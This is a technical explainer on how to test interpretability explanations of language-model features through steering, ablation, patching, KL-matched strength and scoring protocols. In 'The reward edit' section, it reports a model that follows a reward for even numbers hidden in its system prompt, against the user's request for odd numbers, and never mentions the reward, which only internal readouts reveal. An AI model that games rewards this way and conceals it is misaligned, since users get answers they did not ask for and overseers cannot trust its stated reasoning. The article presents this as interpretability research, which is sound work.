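### The rabbit edit

The mouse edit also replaced "habit" with "house" in the verbalizer's text. At the line break, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the vector $\alpha \lVert h \rVert \Delta / \lVert \Delta \rVert$, where $\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edit}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{orig}})$ is the difference between the two reconstructions. From $\alpha = 0.5$ upwards, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fewer than 80% of lines ended in either word because some became incoherent. The researchers report a success rate of roughly 50% but do not define success.

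They also tried replacing the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text and rescaled to the original length. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. If replacement in Opus had been the declared test, the forecast would have failed.

The edit implies a direction, so the researchers presumably expected "mouse" before they ran it. They do not say whether they recorded a forecast, a steering strength or a pass mark in advance. They describe the rhyme as changing "at a sufficient steering strength", a threshold they report from the results. The experiment is best read as a check on the explanation in which the direction of the effect, but not its size, was clear beforehand.

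### The reward edit

The same researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, with a line of code in the system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbalizer's texts did. Without the line, the model always gave an odd number.

The researchers edited those texts so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". They worked at the closing ">" of the reward tag, where the model strongly encoded the information, and averaged the resulting directions over five sampled explanations:

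$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \Delta_i, \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \bar{\Delta}$$

Here each $\Delta_i$ is proportional to the difference between the edited and original reconstructions. Over ten repetitions with new explanations, steering raised the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

The edit did not mention odd numbers, so edited words could not leak into the output as they might have with "mouse". But the forecast needs a longer bridging assumption, that later layers use the reward information at that token to determine whether the output is odd or even. A competing explanation is that the edit erased the reward information instead of reversing it, which would have the same effect because the model gives odd numbers when no reward is present.

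A different prompt could distinguish reversal from erasure. If the user asked for any integer, reversal should produce a smaller share of even numbers than the model gives without the reward line, while erasure should produce about the same share.

Here too, the expected direction follows from the edit, but the researchers do not say whether they fixed a forecast in advance, and they report no pass mark. They warn that small changes in the prompt could affect the model's choice between odd and even, and that the original behaviour did not appear to replicate on the public API. A forecast for this case would have to specify the exact prompt and sampling settings.

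Vitenko did set some pass marks before testing. He averaged many "continue" edits into one direction that shortens the model's reasoning, and he allowed an accuracy loss of at most two percentage points, including statistical uncertainty. The method passed on a set of school mathematics problems but failed on the harder MATH-500 set, where accuracy fell by 3.05 points.

### A completed forecast sheet

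The sheet below turns the rabbit case into a forecast for a new run. All its numbers are invented. The main intervention edits only the two rhyme words, and a separate patch tests the bridging assumption. A time-stamped copy would show that the forecast came before the result.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The verbalizer's text at the line break after "grab it" suggests that the verse will end in "rabbit". |
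| Claim under test | The activation at the line break carries the planned rhyme word. |
| Bridging assumption | Later layers use this activation to choose the last word of the second line, and no other token overrides it. |
| Layer and token | The layer on which the autoencoder was trained; the line-break token only. |
| Intervention and strength | Change "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", reconstruct both texts, and add the difference at $\alpha = 0.5$. |
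| Prompts | The carrot couplet only: 100 sampled lines with steering and 100 without, at the same sampling settings. |
| Output measured | The last word of the second line, ignoring punctuation. Incoherent lines count as misses. |
| Forecast | At least 40 of the 100 steered lines end in "mouse" or "house", with 50 to 65 most likely. At most 20 end in "rabbit". |
| Confidence | 70% that both limits hold. |
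| What should stay unchanged | At least 80 steered lines are still coherent, single lines of verse. The words before the rhyme may change. |
| Random-direction control | A random push of the same length gives "mouse" or "house" in at most 5 of 100 lines. |
| Test of the assumption | Replace the whole activation with one from a couplet that the model naturally ends in "mouse". At least 40 of 100 lines should switch to "mouse" or "house". |
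| Counts against the explanation | Fewer than 20 steered lines end in "mouse" or "house", although the whole-activation patch works. |
| Inconclusive | The whole-activation patch fails, more than 20 steered lines are incoherent, or the result falls between the limits for passing and failing. |

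## Choosing the intervention and setting its strength

The forecast sheet for the rabbit case specifies one intervention and one strength, $\alpha = 0.5$. The same explanation could get the opposite result with a different intervention or strength. Removing a feature tests a different claim from amplifying it. A weak intervention may change nothing, and a very strong one can make almost any feature look easy to explain.

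### The main interventions

In this table, $h$ is the activation, $d$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the feature's value at that token, and $\bar a$ is its average value over ordinary text.

| Intervention | New activation | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $h - a\,d$ | Does the output depend on the feature here? |
| Mean ablation | $h + (\bar a - a)\,d$ | Does it depend on the feature differing from its usual value? |
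| Clamping to a value $c$ | $h + (c - a)\,d$ | As for ablation if $c$ is low, as for adding a direction if $c$ is high |
| Adding a direction $v$ at strength $s$ | $h + s\,v$ | Is the direction enough to produce the effect? |
| Patching | $h_{\text{source}}$ | Does this activation carry the difference between the two runs? |
| Steering with an edited explanation | $h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \Delta / \lVert \Delta \rVert$ | Does the rewording correspond to a direction with the forecast effect? |

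Zero is a sensible replacement value for a sparse autoencoder latent, because most latents are zero most of the time. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 latents were active at once. Other directions in the residual stream may almost never be zero, so setting them to zero could disturb the model simply because the value is unusual. Mean ablation avoids this by using the direction's average value instead.

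Clamping a feature to a constant has a similar problem. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that the same constant can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts. They therefore set the chosen feature to $\alpha$ times the largest feature value in that activation, which makes it the largest feature whenever $\alpha$ is above 1.

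The vector from an edited explanation can be reused across tests. Vitenko took his "continue" direction from a single reasoning trace and reused it on new problems, adding it only at paragraph boundaries. Reusing a vector saves compute, but it tests whether the direction works in general rather than whether one explanation correctly describes one activation.

### What removal and addition test

Ablation shows whether the output depends on a feature in a particular context, but only if the feature is active there, since setting a zero to zero changes nothing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares two rankings of features by their predicted influence on GPT-2's judgement of film reviews, one made separately for each sentence and one averaged over all sentences. Across all candidate features, the per-sentence ranking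 agreed far better with the measured size of ablation effects (an average correlation of 0.41, compared with −0.27 for the averaged ranking). Among only the features active in the sentence, this advantage disappeared (0.20 compared with 0.29), which shows that much of it had come from distinguishing active features from inactive ones.

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce an effect in that context and at that strength. It doesn't show that the model normally produces the effect this way. Patching both removes the old information and adds the new.

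Whether a patch is enough to change the answer also depends on how much of the run it replaces. Shih and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples. They then patched in the final token's activation from a prompt with the correct answers. Patching at one chosen layer and every later layer produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts, while patching at the chosen layer alone gave 1.4% of that improvement in Qwen and none in Llama. A forecast that the single-layer patch would restore the task would have failed, even though the correct information could change the answer when patched into the later layers too.

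### Why strength decides results

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of steering Gemma-2 with a feature associated with hair. The model had to continue the prompt "She saw a". With weak steering, it wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it might have done without steering. With moderate steering, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess. With strong steering, it repeated the word "hair", which made the feature easy to identify, but it no longer wrote sentences.

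Strong steering can also suggest the wrong description of a feature. Another of their features fires on the word "primary" and has no useful steering effect at moderate strengths. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A reader who saw only this output might conclude that the feature makes the model write about education.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* states that a strong enough intervention can force the model towards one fixed output distribution. A fair comparison between explanations therefore requires interventions of equal strength.

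### Measuring strength with KL divergence

The same study defines strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention:

$$\sigma(I) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\ln \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_I(t \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $t$ runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, $p$ gives the unmodified probabilities and $p_I$ gives the probabilities under intervention $I$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing changed. In an invented example, a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An intervention that makes them equally likely has a strength of

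$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

and one that swaps the two probabilities has a strength of about 1.76 nats.

To give every feature the same strength, the researchers used a binary search. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target is 0.5 nats and the experimenter starts with a range of multipliers from 0 to 16:

1. A multiplier of 8 gives 1.10 nats, which is too strong, so the answer lies between 0 and 8.
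2. A multiplier of 4 gives 0.28 nats, which is too weak, so it lies between 4 and 8.
3. A multiplier of 6 gives 0.63 nats, still too strong.
4. A multiplier of 5 gives 0.46 nats, which is within 10% of the target, and the search stops.

Another feature might need a multiplier of 40 to reach the same strength. The study used the same 10% tolerance and tuned each feature to several KL values on 30 prompts. It cut each prompt off at the first token on which the feature fired and intervened from that token onwards. KL did not always rise steadily with the multiplier, so the search sometimes missed the target KL. The researchers therefore reported the average KL they obtained, as other studies should.

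The search for a strength uses only the vectors, the prompts and the output probabilities. Nobody has to read the explanation, so the choice of strength can't be biased towards the explanation.

### Why equal length is not equal KL

A simpler approach is to give every push the same length, or norm. Later layers respond strongly to some directions and ignore others, however, so two pushes of equal length can have very different effects. For a small push $s\,v$, the relationship is approximately

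$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\, v^\top F\, v$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, records how sensitive the output probabilities are to each change in the activation. The length of the push depends only on $s$ and $v$, whereas KL also depends on $F$. Random directions usually disturb the output less than feature directions of the same length, which is why *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) matches its random controls on output divergence instead.

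The formula holds only for small interventions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) steered a model's output from one US state to another, such as from Kansas to Oklahoma, by ablating features for the first state and amplifying features for the second. At multipliers between 5 and 20, KL divergence rose almost linearly for eight of the ten pairs, but the slope varied fivefold between pairs, so using the same multiplier for every pair would have produced interventions of quite different strengths.

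Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that the choice of standard can change a yes-or-no result. They patched features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". They made each patch twice, once with the values the sparse autoencoder normally assigns to its features and once with alternative values that rebuilt the activation at least as well. They then rescaled the second patch to match the first.

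On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the first patch switched the answer 175 times. When the second patch had the same total length as the first, it failed to switch 11 of those answers and switched one that the first patch had not. When it had the same KL, it produced the same answer as the first patch on every input. The average difference in effect between the patches was 0.181 logits (the model's raw token scores) with equal length and 0.021 with equal KL.

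KL matching had an advantage here, though, because Zhang and colleagues calculated KL on the test inputs and included the probabilities of "is" and "are". The calibration therefore already contained information about the effect they wanted to compare. When they left the two answer words out of the KL calculation, matching still brought the patches closer than no rescaling did on "is" and "are", but it made them differ more on a task with "himself" and "herself". On 24 inputs for that second task, matching lengths separately at each token gave the closest agreement. The two patches pointed in nearly the same direction on those inputs, but their length was distributed differently over the sentence.

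For a forecast test, it is safer to measure KL on text outside the test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions at a small, fixed KL on neutral sentences, but warns that directions matched this way may still disrupt the task by different amounts. Matching also isn't always possible. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used unrelated prompts and found a match for 94.7% of the control directions it tried. The experimenter should decide beforehand what to do with directions that can't be matched.

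KL is the better standard for comparing explanations of different features, but it can fail to show that an intervention is extremely large. A direction with little effect on later layers may need an enormous length to reach the target KL. Experimenters should therefore also report the length, preferably as a multiple of the size of naturally occurring changes.

### Steering at natural scale

The gap that Shih and colleagues found between large and natural-sized pushes comes from running the same steering vectors at two lengths. They first chose a strength that worked well on separate prompts, which they call the calibrated scale. They then shrank each vector to the length of the natural change, meaning the difference between the final token's activation on the correct prompt and on the shuffled one. They expressed each effect as a share of the improvement from patching all later layers:

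$$E(c) = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i(c)}{\sum_i G_i}$$

For prompt $i$, $\Delta_i(c)$ is how much intervention $c$ increases the log-probability of the target answer relative to the alternative, and $G_i$ is the increase from the full patch.

| Model and task | Length at calibrated scale | Median natural change | Effect at calibrated scale | Effect at natural scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, present to past tense | 210.8 | 2.74 | 0.544 | 0.007 |
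| Llama, English to Spanish | 20.2 | 0.78 | 0.824 | 0.017 |

An explanation that the direction represents "translate into Spanish" would pass at the first scale and fail at the second. That pass would show only that the direction can control the answer. The single-layer patch failed at the same place, so the natural-scale failure may come from the location and not the direction. Shih and colleagues also picked one task and layer per model where steering was strong, so we don't know how common such a large gap is.

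If a claim is about what the model ordinarily does, the forecast should specify an intervention strength within the natural range. A stronger intervention can still test whether a direction is useful for control, but the conclusion should then be stated as one about control.

### When the coefficient changes the scores

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are language models trained to have a quirk, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained several versions of each model by different methods, adjusting the training so that the versions showed the quirk about equally often.

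The researchers steered each version of the model along the average difference between its activations and those of a reference model. A language model then compared steered and unsteered replies to unrelated prompts and guessed the version's quirk, and another language model scored the guess from 1 to 5. For each version, the researchers used the largest steering strength that kept its text coherent, so versions with the same quirk often had different strengths.

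The researchers ran what they describe as a limited, informal check, using one shared coefficient for all versions with the same quirk. Using the smallest coefficient in the group tended to lower the high scores, while using the largest did not raise the low ones. They took this as support for setting each coefficient individually, but they also say that differences in the largest usable strength might explain some of the differences in scores. A version could look easier to interpret partly because it can be tested at a higher strength. The researchers published no numbers for this check, so it is a reason to test several strengths but does not show how much strength matters.

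*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how an intervention's effect changes with strength and whether the effect reverses when the intervention is reversed. Both measurements would help when scoring explanations. Readers should know if a forecast succeeds only within a narrow range of strengths.

### Reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation imperfectly. If an experimenter edits one latent and replaces the activation with the reconstruction, the model receives the autoencoder's errors along with the edit, so its output could change even without the edit.

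One solution is to add the error back. Let $z$ be the list of latent values, $D$ the matrix of their directions and $b$ a constant vector. The error is $\varepsilon = h - (Dz + b)$, and the edited activation becomes

$$h' = Dz' + b + \varepsilon = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ contains the edited values. If $z' = z$, the activation doesn't change at all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* uses this method for zero ablation.

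Xie and Al-Moubayed instead compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. Both runs contain the original reconstruction error, so the difference between them comes from the edit. But neither run uses the model's real activations, so the edit could have a different effect in the intact model. Adding the error back is usually better for testing explanations of the intact model.

To compare methods, Bhalla and colleagues measure intervention strength as the normalised distance between the original activation and the edited reconstruction. That distance includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so an inaccurate autoencoder can appear to make a strong intervention.

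### Token positions

The intervention should cover the tokens that the explanation is about. That usually means one token for a verbalizer's text and, for a feature label, every token where the feature fires.

Xie and Al-Moubayed ranked features by their predicted influence at the last token, then tested the rankings by steering. The rankings matched the measured effect sizes better when the researchers steered only the last token than when they steered every token. Steering every token had made the rankings look less accurate than they were.

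### Features that barely move the output

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly promote particular words. They first list the 20 words the feature should promote, using the logit lens, the same matrix multiplication as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' cheaper labelling method. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and calculate

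$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r'}{|V|}\right)p' - \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the best-ranked word on the list before the intervention, $p'$ and $r'$ are the same quantities afterwards, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

In samples of 100 features per layer from two Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse. Features in between scored low on both, perhaps because they serve intermediate steps. A trigger label such as "the word 'primary'" can therefore be accurate for an early feature even though steering that feature reveals nothing useful.

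Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of features and made steering more successful. This filter is sensible for controlling a model but risky for testing explanations, because the output score measures whether a feature promotes the words on its logit-lens list. If the explanation came from the same list, the filter mostly keeps features whose explanations are right. A filter based on KL divergence avoids this problem because it measures only how much the output changes.

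Even at matched KL, explanations of early-layer features scored poorly in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, so intervening on these features can change the output in ways that are hard to describe. Experimenters should report results by layer, since an average over all layers could mostly reflect which layers they sampled.

### Checking that the intervention took effect

A failed forecast counts against an explanation only if the intervention worked. To check this, the experimenter needs a positive control, an intervention that should change the output whether or not the explanation is true. In the rabbit case, the whole-activation patch on the forecast sheet can serve as one. If that patch also fails, patching several later layers can show whether the prompt and code allow the change. The prompt must also be open enough for the change to appear. Bhalla and colleagues used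 210 open-ended prompts because a question with one correct answer gives a feature about unicorns little chance to appear.

The intervention needs its own pass criterion. Xie and Al-Moubayed set theirs on data not used in the final test. They tried four multiples of the features' typical active value and chose the smallest that moved a sentiment probe's probability by at least 0.02 on average, while leaving fewer than 25% of its outputs close to 0 or 1. These limits exclude interventions that do nothing or that overwhelm the model. However, a shift of 0.02 is small, and the probe measures the same concept as their main test. KL divergence on neutral text is a more independent measure for testing explanations.

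The intervention strength also needs a separate limit to keep the text coherent. In the experiments with US states, none of the 30 observations produced a hit once KL reached 12 nats, so *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses that value as a veto. This threshold is specific to those experiments and far too high to guarantee readable text elsewhere. Arad and colleagues choose the strength that best balances producing words from the feature's list with keeping the text fluent. Again, this works for steering, but it sets the strength of the test according to how well the forecast succeeds.

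An additive intervention would reasonably pass if the KL is within 10% of its target on neutral prompts, the added vector's length stays within the feature's natural range, and at least 80% of the outputs are coherent. For ablation, the feature must have been active before the edit, and the KL should be reported but not adjusted to match a target. The 10% tolerance has a precedent, while the 80% threshold is a judgement that depends on the task. Whoever applies these rules should see the vectors and outputs but not the explanations. If the intervention or the positive control fails its criteria, the result is inconclusive and should not count as a failed forecast.

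## Matching explanations to outputs after the intervention

Once an intervention has passed its checks, the easiest way to score an explanation is to show a judge the altered output and ask how well the explanation fits it. Researchers have scored thousands of features this way because nobody has to write a forecast for each one.

Matching an explanation to an output after the intervention is a weaker test than forecasting the output, because the judge never commits to an outcome. For example, a judge might accept the label "animals" for a feature because the model writes about a vet's waiting room when the feature is amplified. The judge would also have accepted a zoo, a leather saddle or a recipe for lamb, and nobody said beforehand which of these would appear, how often, or what result would count against the label. A judge who already has the text can also find a connection that no reader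 of the label would have predicted. A high score therefore means only that the explanation fits the output better than it fits some alternative, such as the unaltered text or another feature's output.

### Simulated activations in place of real ones

The earliest protocol has no judge. OpenAI developed ablation scoring in 2023 for its neuron labels. The method uses a label to rebuild the neuron's activations and then measures how far the output moves. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the procedure for each text is:

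1. A simulator uses the label to predict the neuron's activation on every token.
2. The experimenter runs the subject model with these predictions in place of the real activations and records the next-token probabilities.
3. The experimenter runs the model again with the neuron fixed at its average activation.
4. Software compares both sets of probabilities with those of the unmodified model.

The score is

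$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\Vert\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\Vert\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's output on text $x$, $n$ is the neuron's activation, $s(x)$ is the simulator's prediction and $\mu$ is the average. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, averaged here over token positions. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations reproduce the original output exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than the average. In an invented example, fixing the neuron at its average moves the output by 0.020 and the simulated activations move it by 0.005, so the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

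Unlike a correlation between simulated and real activations, this score penalises the simulator's errors only to the extent that they change the output. But it still tests how well the explanation predicts when the neuron fires, because the simulator supplies only the activations and the subject model's own weights turn them into an effect. The label "business and financial competition" could therefore score close to 1 for the feature that promotes "war", even though the label doesn't mention that effect.

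Ablation scoring is also expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that simulating activations on 100 texts per feature costs between $3,600 and $18,700 for 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Ablation scoring requires this simulation plus extra runs of the subject model. OpenAI mostly used the correlation instead, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy, though Huang and colleagues later cast doubt on this with their neuron swaps.

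*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) applied the same idea to many neurons at once. The researchers replaced the first layer of a sparse MLP with a simulator that predicted each neuron's activation from its explanation and the surrounding text. The model's prediction error rose about as much as when they set the MLP's output to zero. Sparse autoencoder latents in the residual stream gave similar results. Together, the explanations preserved almost none of what the layer contributed, though individual explanations could still be useful, since small errors in many of them could add up to this result.

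### Reading the label off the altered text

Intervention scoring, from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, reverses the usual direction of prediction. A language model reads the altered text, and the score depends on how probable the label becomes:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\ln p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ln p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the label, $i$ is text that the subject model writes under the intervention, and $g$ is text that it writes without it. The quantity $-\ln p$ is called surprisal, so $S$ is the average amount by which the intervention makes the label less surprising. For each feature, the researchers proceeded as follows:

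1. They ranked passages by the feature's peak activation and sampled eight from each fifth of the ranking, which gave 40 prompts. Ten went to the explainer and 30 were for scoring.
2. The explainer received the ten prompts, each with the tokens whose probability rose most under the intervention, and wrote a short summary such as "numbers".
3. The subject model continued each of the 30 scoring prompts by up to eight tokens, once with the feature amplified to a fixed KL divergence and once without.
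4. The scorer read each text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers recorded the probability that it gave to the label as the continuation.

Llama-3.1 8B was both explainer and scorer. The researchers used its base version, which has not been trained to follow instructions, for scoring because they expected its probabilities to be better calibrated.

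Suppose that the label's log-probability is −8.3 after the ordinary text and −6.0 after the altered text. The score for that prompt is

$$-6.0 - (-8.3) = 2.3 \text{ nats}, \qquad e^{2.3} \approx 10$$

so the label has become about ten times as probable. It is still improbable, having gone from roughly 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 400. This is normal, because a scorer could describe the same text in many other words. The feature's score is the average over all 30 prompts, and prompts where the label became less probable lower it.

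There is a link to forecasting here. By Bayes' theorem, a scorer with perfectly consistent probabilities would satisfy

$$\ln p(z \mid i) - \ln p(z \mid g) = \ln\frac{p(i \mid z)}{p(i)} - \ln\frac{p(g \mid z)}{p(g)}$$

The right-hand side is how much the label helps to predict the altered text, minus how much it helps to predict the ordinary text. If a scorer's probabilities for the label given the text are consistent with its probabilities for the text given the label, a high score means that the label is useful for prediction. A real language model's probabilities may not be consistent in this way, so the only way to find out whether a label helps someone predict the text is to ask them to predict it.

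The main results come from layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B. Features from a trained sparse autoencoder scored higher than features from an autoencoder with 131,072 randomly drawn directions, and the gap grew with stronger interventions. Real labels also scored higher than labels shuffled between features. Scores rose in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output, but the random autoencoder's features stayed hard to describe even there.

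The researchers also compared intervention scores with fuzzing, an activation-based score. In fuzzing, a language model reads a label and some texts with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the label covers the marked tokens. The two scores had a slight negative correlation. Each feature had two labels, one written from its activations for fuzzing and one from its effects for intervention scoring. The correlation therefore means that features whose triggers are hard to describe tend to have effects that are slightly easier to describe, not that labels which predict activations well predict effects badly. For example, the activation-based label for the "reputation" feature scored only 0.6 on a test where random labels score about 0.5. The pattern is not general, since there was little correlation in early layers or in layer 41.

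### Picking the right set out of three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead asked the judge, GPT-4o mini, to pick which of three sets of texts matched a feature's description. One set came from the described feature and the other two from random features. To make each set, they had the subject model continue three open-ended beginnings, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens while they held the feature at a fixed value. They ran each beginning four times, with two positive and two negative values chosen to reach KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5, so each set had 12 texts. A description passes if the judge picks the correct set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

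One description was "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". With the feature amplified, the model wrote about a contagious new epidemic, the opioid crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative values, it wrote about films, software and job-hunting. The amplified outputs made the choice easy, even though the other half of the set had nothing to do with the description.

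An accurate description of what triggers a feature can still fail this test. A plain-language version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives the example of a Gemma-2-2B feature that fires most strongly on words like "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". Its output tokens are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", as in "election year". A judge looking for political events in the altered text could easily pick the wrong set.

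The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. "Top inputs" descriptions come from the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. "Logit lens" and "token changes" are the two output-based methods. The last column gives results for all three descriptions joined end to end. The 95% intervals range from ±1.9 to ±2.9 percentage points.

| Features | Top inputs | Logit lens | Token changes | All three joined |
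|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MLP neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.2 |

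At least one output-based method beat the input-based descriptions in six of the seven groups, though by only 0.2 points in Llama's residual stream. The largest gap was 8.9 points, for the Llama neurons. For GPT-2's MLP features, input-based descriptions did no better than guessing.

Percentages like these look better than they are, because a third of guesses succeed. If the judge recognises the right set for a share $k$ of features and guesses for the rest, its accuracy is

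$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{3a - 1}{2}$$

Under this simple model, the 49.2% in the first row corresponds to the judge recognising 24% of the features, and the 66.9% corresponds to it recognising 50%. If so, even the best descriptions of Gemma's residual-stream features helped the judge only about half the time.

### An agent that revises its descriptions

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), an agent that runs its own experiments on a feature. It writes separate descriptions of what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. In the paper's example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely".

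The output score uses changes in token scores instead of generated text. The experimenter amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose logits rise or fall. A judge then decides which of them the description covers:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{covered increases} - \text{covered decreases}}{\text{all increases}}$$

In a made-up example, "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, while "fierce" falls by 2, "wild" by 1 and "of" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and none of the decreases, so it scores 5/6 = 0.83. "Adjectives" covers the same increases but also "fierce" and "wild", whose decreases total 3, so it scores (5 − 3)/6 = 0.33. A description needs at least 0.5 to pass, so only "affectionate words" passes.

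On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's average output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' token-change method. However, DAFI's agent runs the intervention and studies the token changes before writing its description. If the description scores low, the agent can revise it or replace the prompts, for up to ten rounds. The token-change method gets one attempt and no feedback. Much of the 38.9-point gain could therefore come from repeated attempts at a test whose results the agent has seen.

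A fairer comparison is with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which could also check its scores and revise over several rounds. Without a budget limit, it scored 54.8% on 25 features and used 13.3 million tokens per feature, whereas DAFI used 0.76 million. DAFI scored lower on Qwen3-1.7B, where it averaged 41.7%, or 49.0% when it started with strategies learned on Gemma.

Better evidence comes from a task that DAFI was not optimising for. Liu and colleagues took 500 pairs of concepts and features from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and had a language model use DAFI's descriptions and scores to predict which features would steer well. Averaged over different numbers of retained features, the steering score was 23.2% higher with this selection than with every feature. It was also 30.5% higher than when features were selected using Arad and colleagues' output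 score, which implies that selecting on output score did slightly worse than using every feature in this test. The task is closer to a forecast because the language model had to predict which features would work, although it did not have to predict what the steered text would contain.

DAFI also estimates how often triggers and effects differ. Among 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, the two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3%. For another 63.7%, they were different but related, as with a feature that fires on "tourism" and promotes names such as "Malibu" and "Puglia". The remaining 7% had no clear connection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had classified 100 features by hand and found similar descriptions for 41%. The two studies used different categories, but both results suggest that a trigger label is often a poor predictor of what an intervention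 will do.

### Costs and blind spots

| Protocol | Work per feature | Data for explaining and scoring | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation scoring | A simulated activation for every token, plus altered runs of the model | Label comes from activations, score from outputs | Label need not mention an effect |
| Intervention scoring | Up to 480 generated tokens, plus the search for a strength | Separate prompts from one pool | Increases only |
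| Choice of three sets | Up to 900 generated tokens and one call to the judge | Different prompts, often the same kind of intervention | Ignored |
| DAFI's output score | About 758,000 tokens, including the other two descriptions | Agent sees the token changes before it is scored | Penalises errors |

Using separate prompts for explaining and scoring prevents an explainer from copying words out of the test texts, but the explanation can still depend on the intervention. An output-based label summarises what amplification did on some prompts, so a good score shows that the effect recurs on others. The writer of an input-based label has a harder task because they have never seen an intervention. Comparing the two kinds of label is useful for choosing a labelling method, but their writers don't have the same information.

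Vague labels do best in the three-way choice, where the alternatives come from random features. If the right set is about pizza toppings, the label "food" is usually enough to identify it. Replacing the random features with closely related ones would make the test harder. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* suggests using similar features as counterexamples for activation-based scores, and notes earlier work in which many labels did not distinguish between such features.

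Intervention scoring handles vague labels better, because a label like "words" is about equally probable after either text and so gains almost nothing. But it can favour long labels, because a label's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and each extra detail that fits the altered text can add to the gain. The researchers acknowledge that none of their scores accounts for length, and they would prefer shorter labels. DAFI's penalty discourages breadth only when enough tokens fall. If the decreases in the invented example had totalled 1 instead of 4, "English words" would have scored 0.83, the same as "affectionate words".

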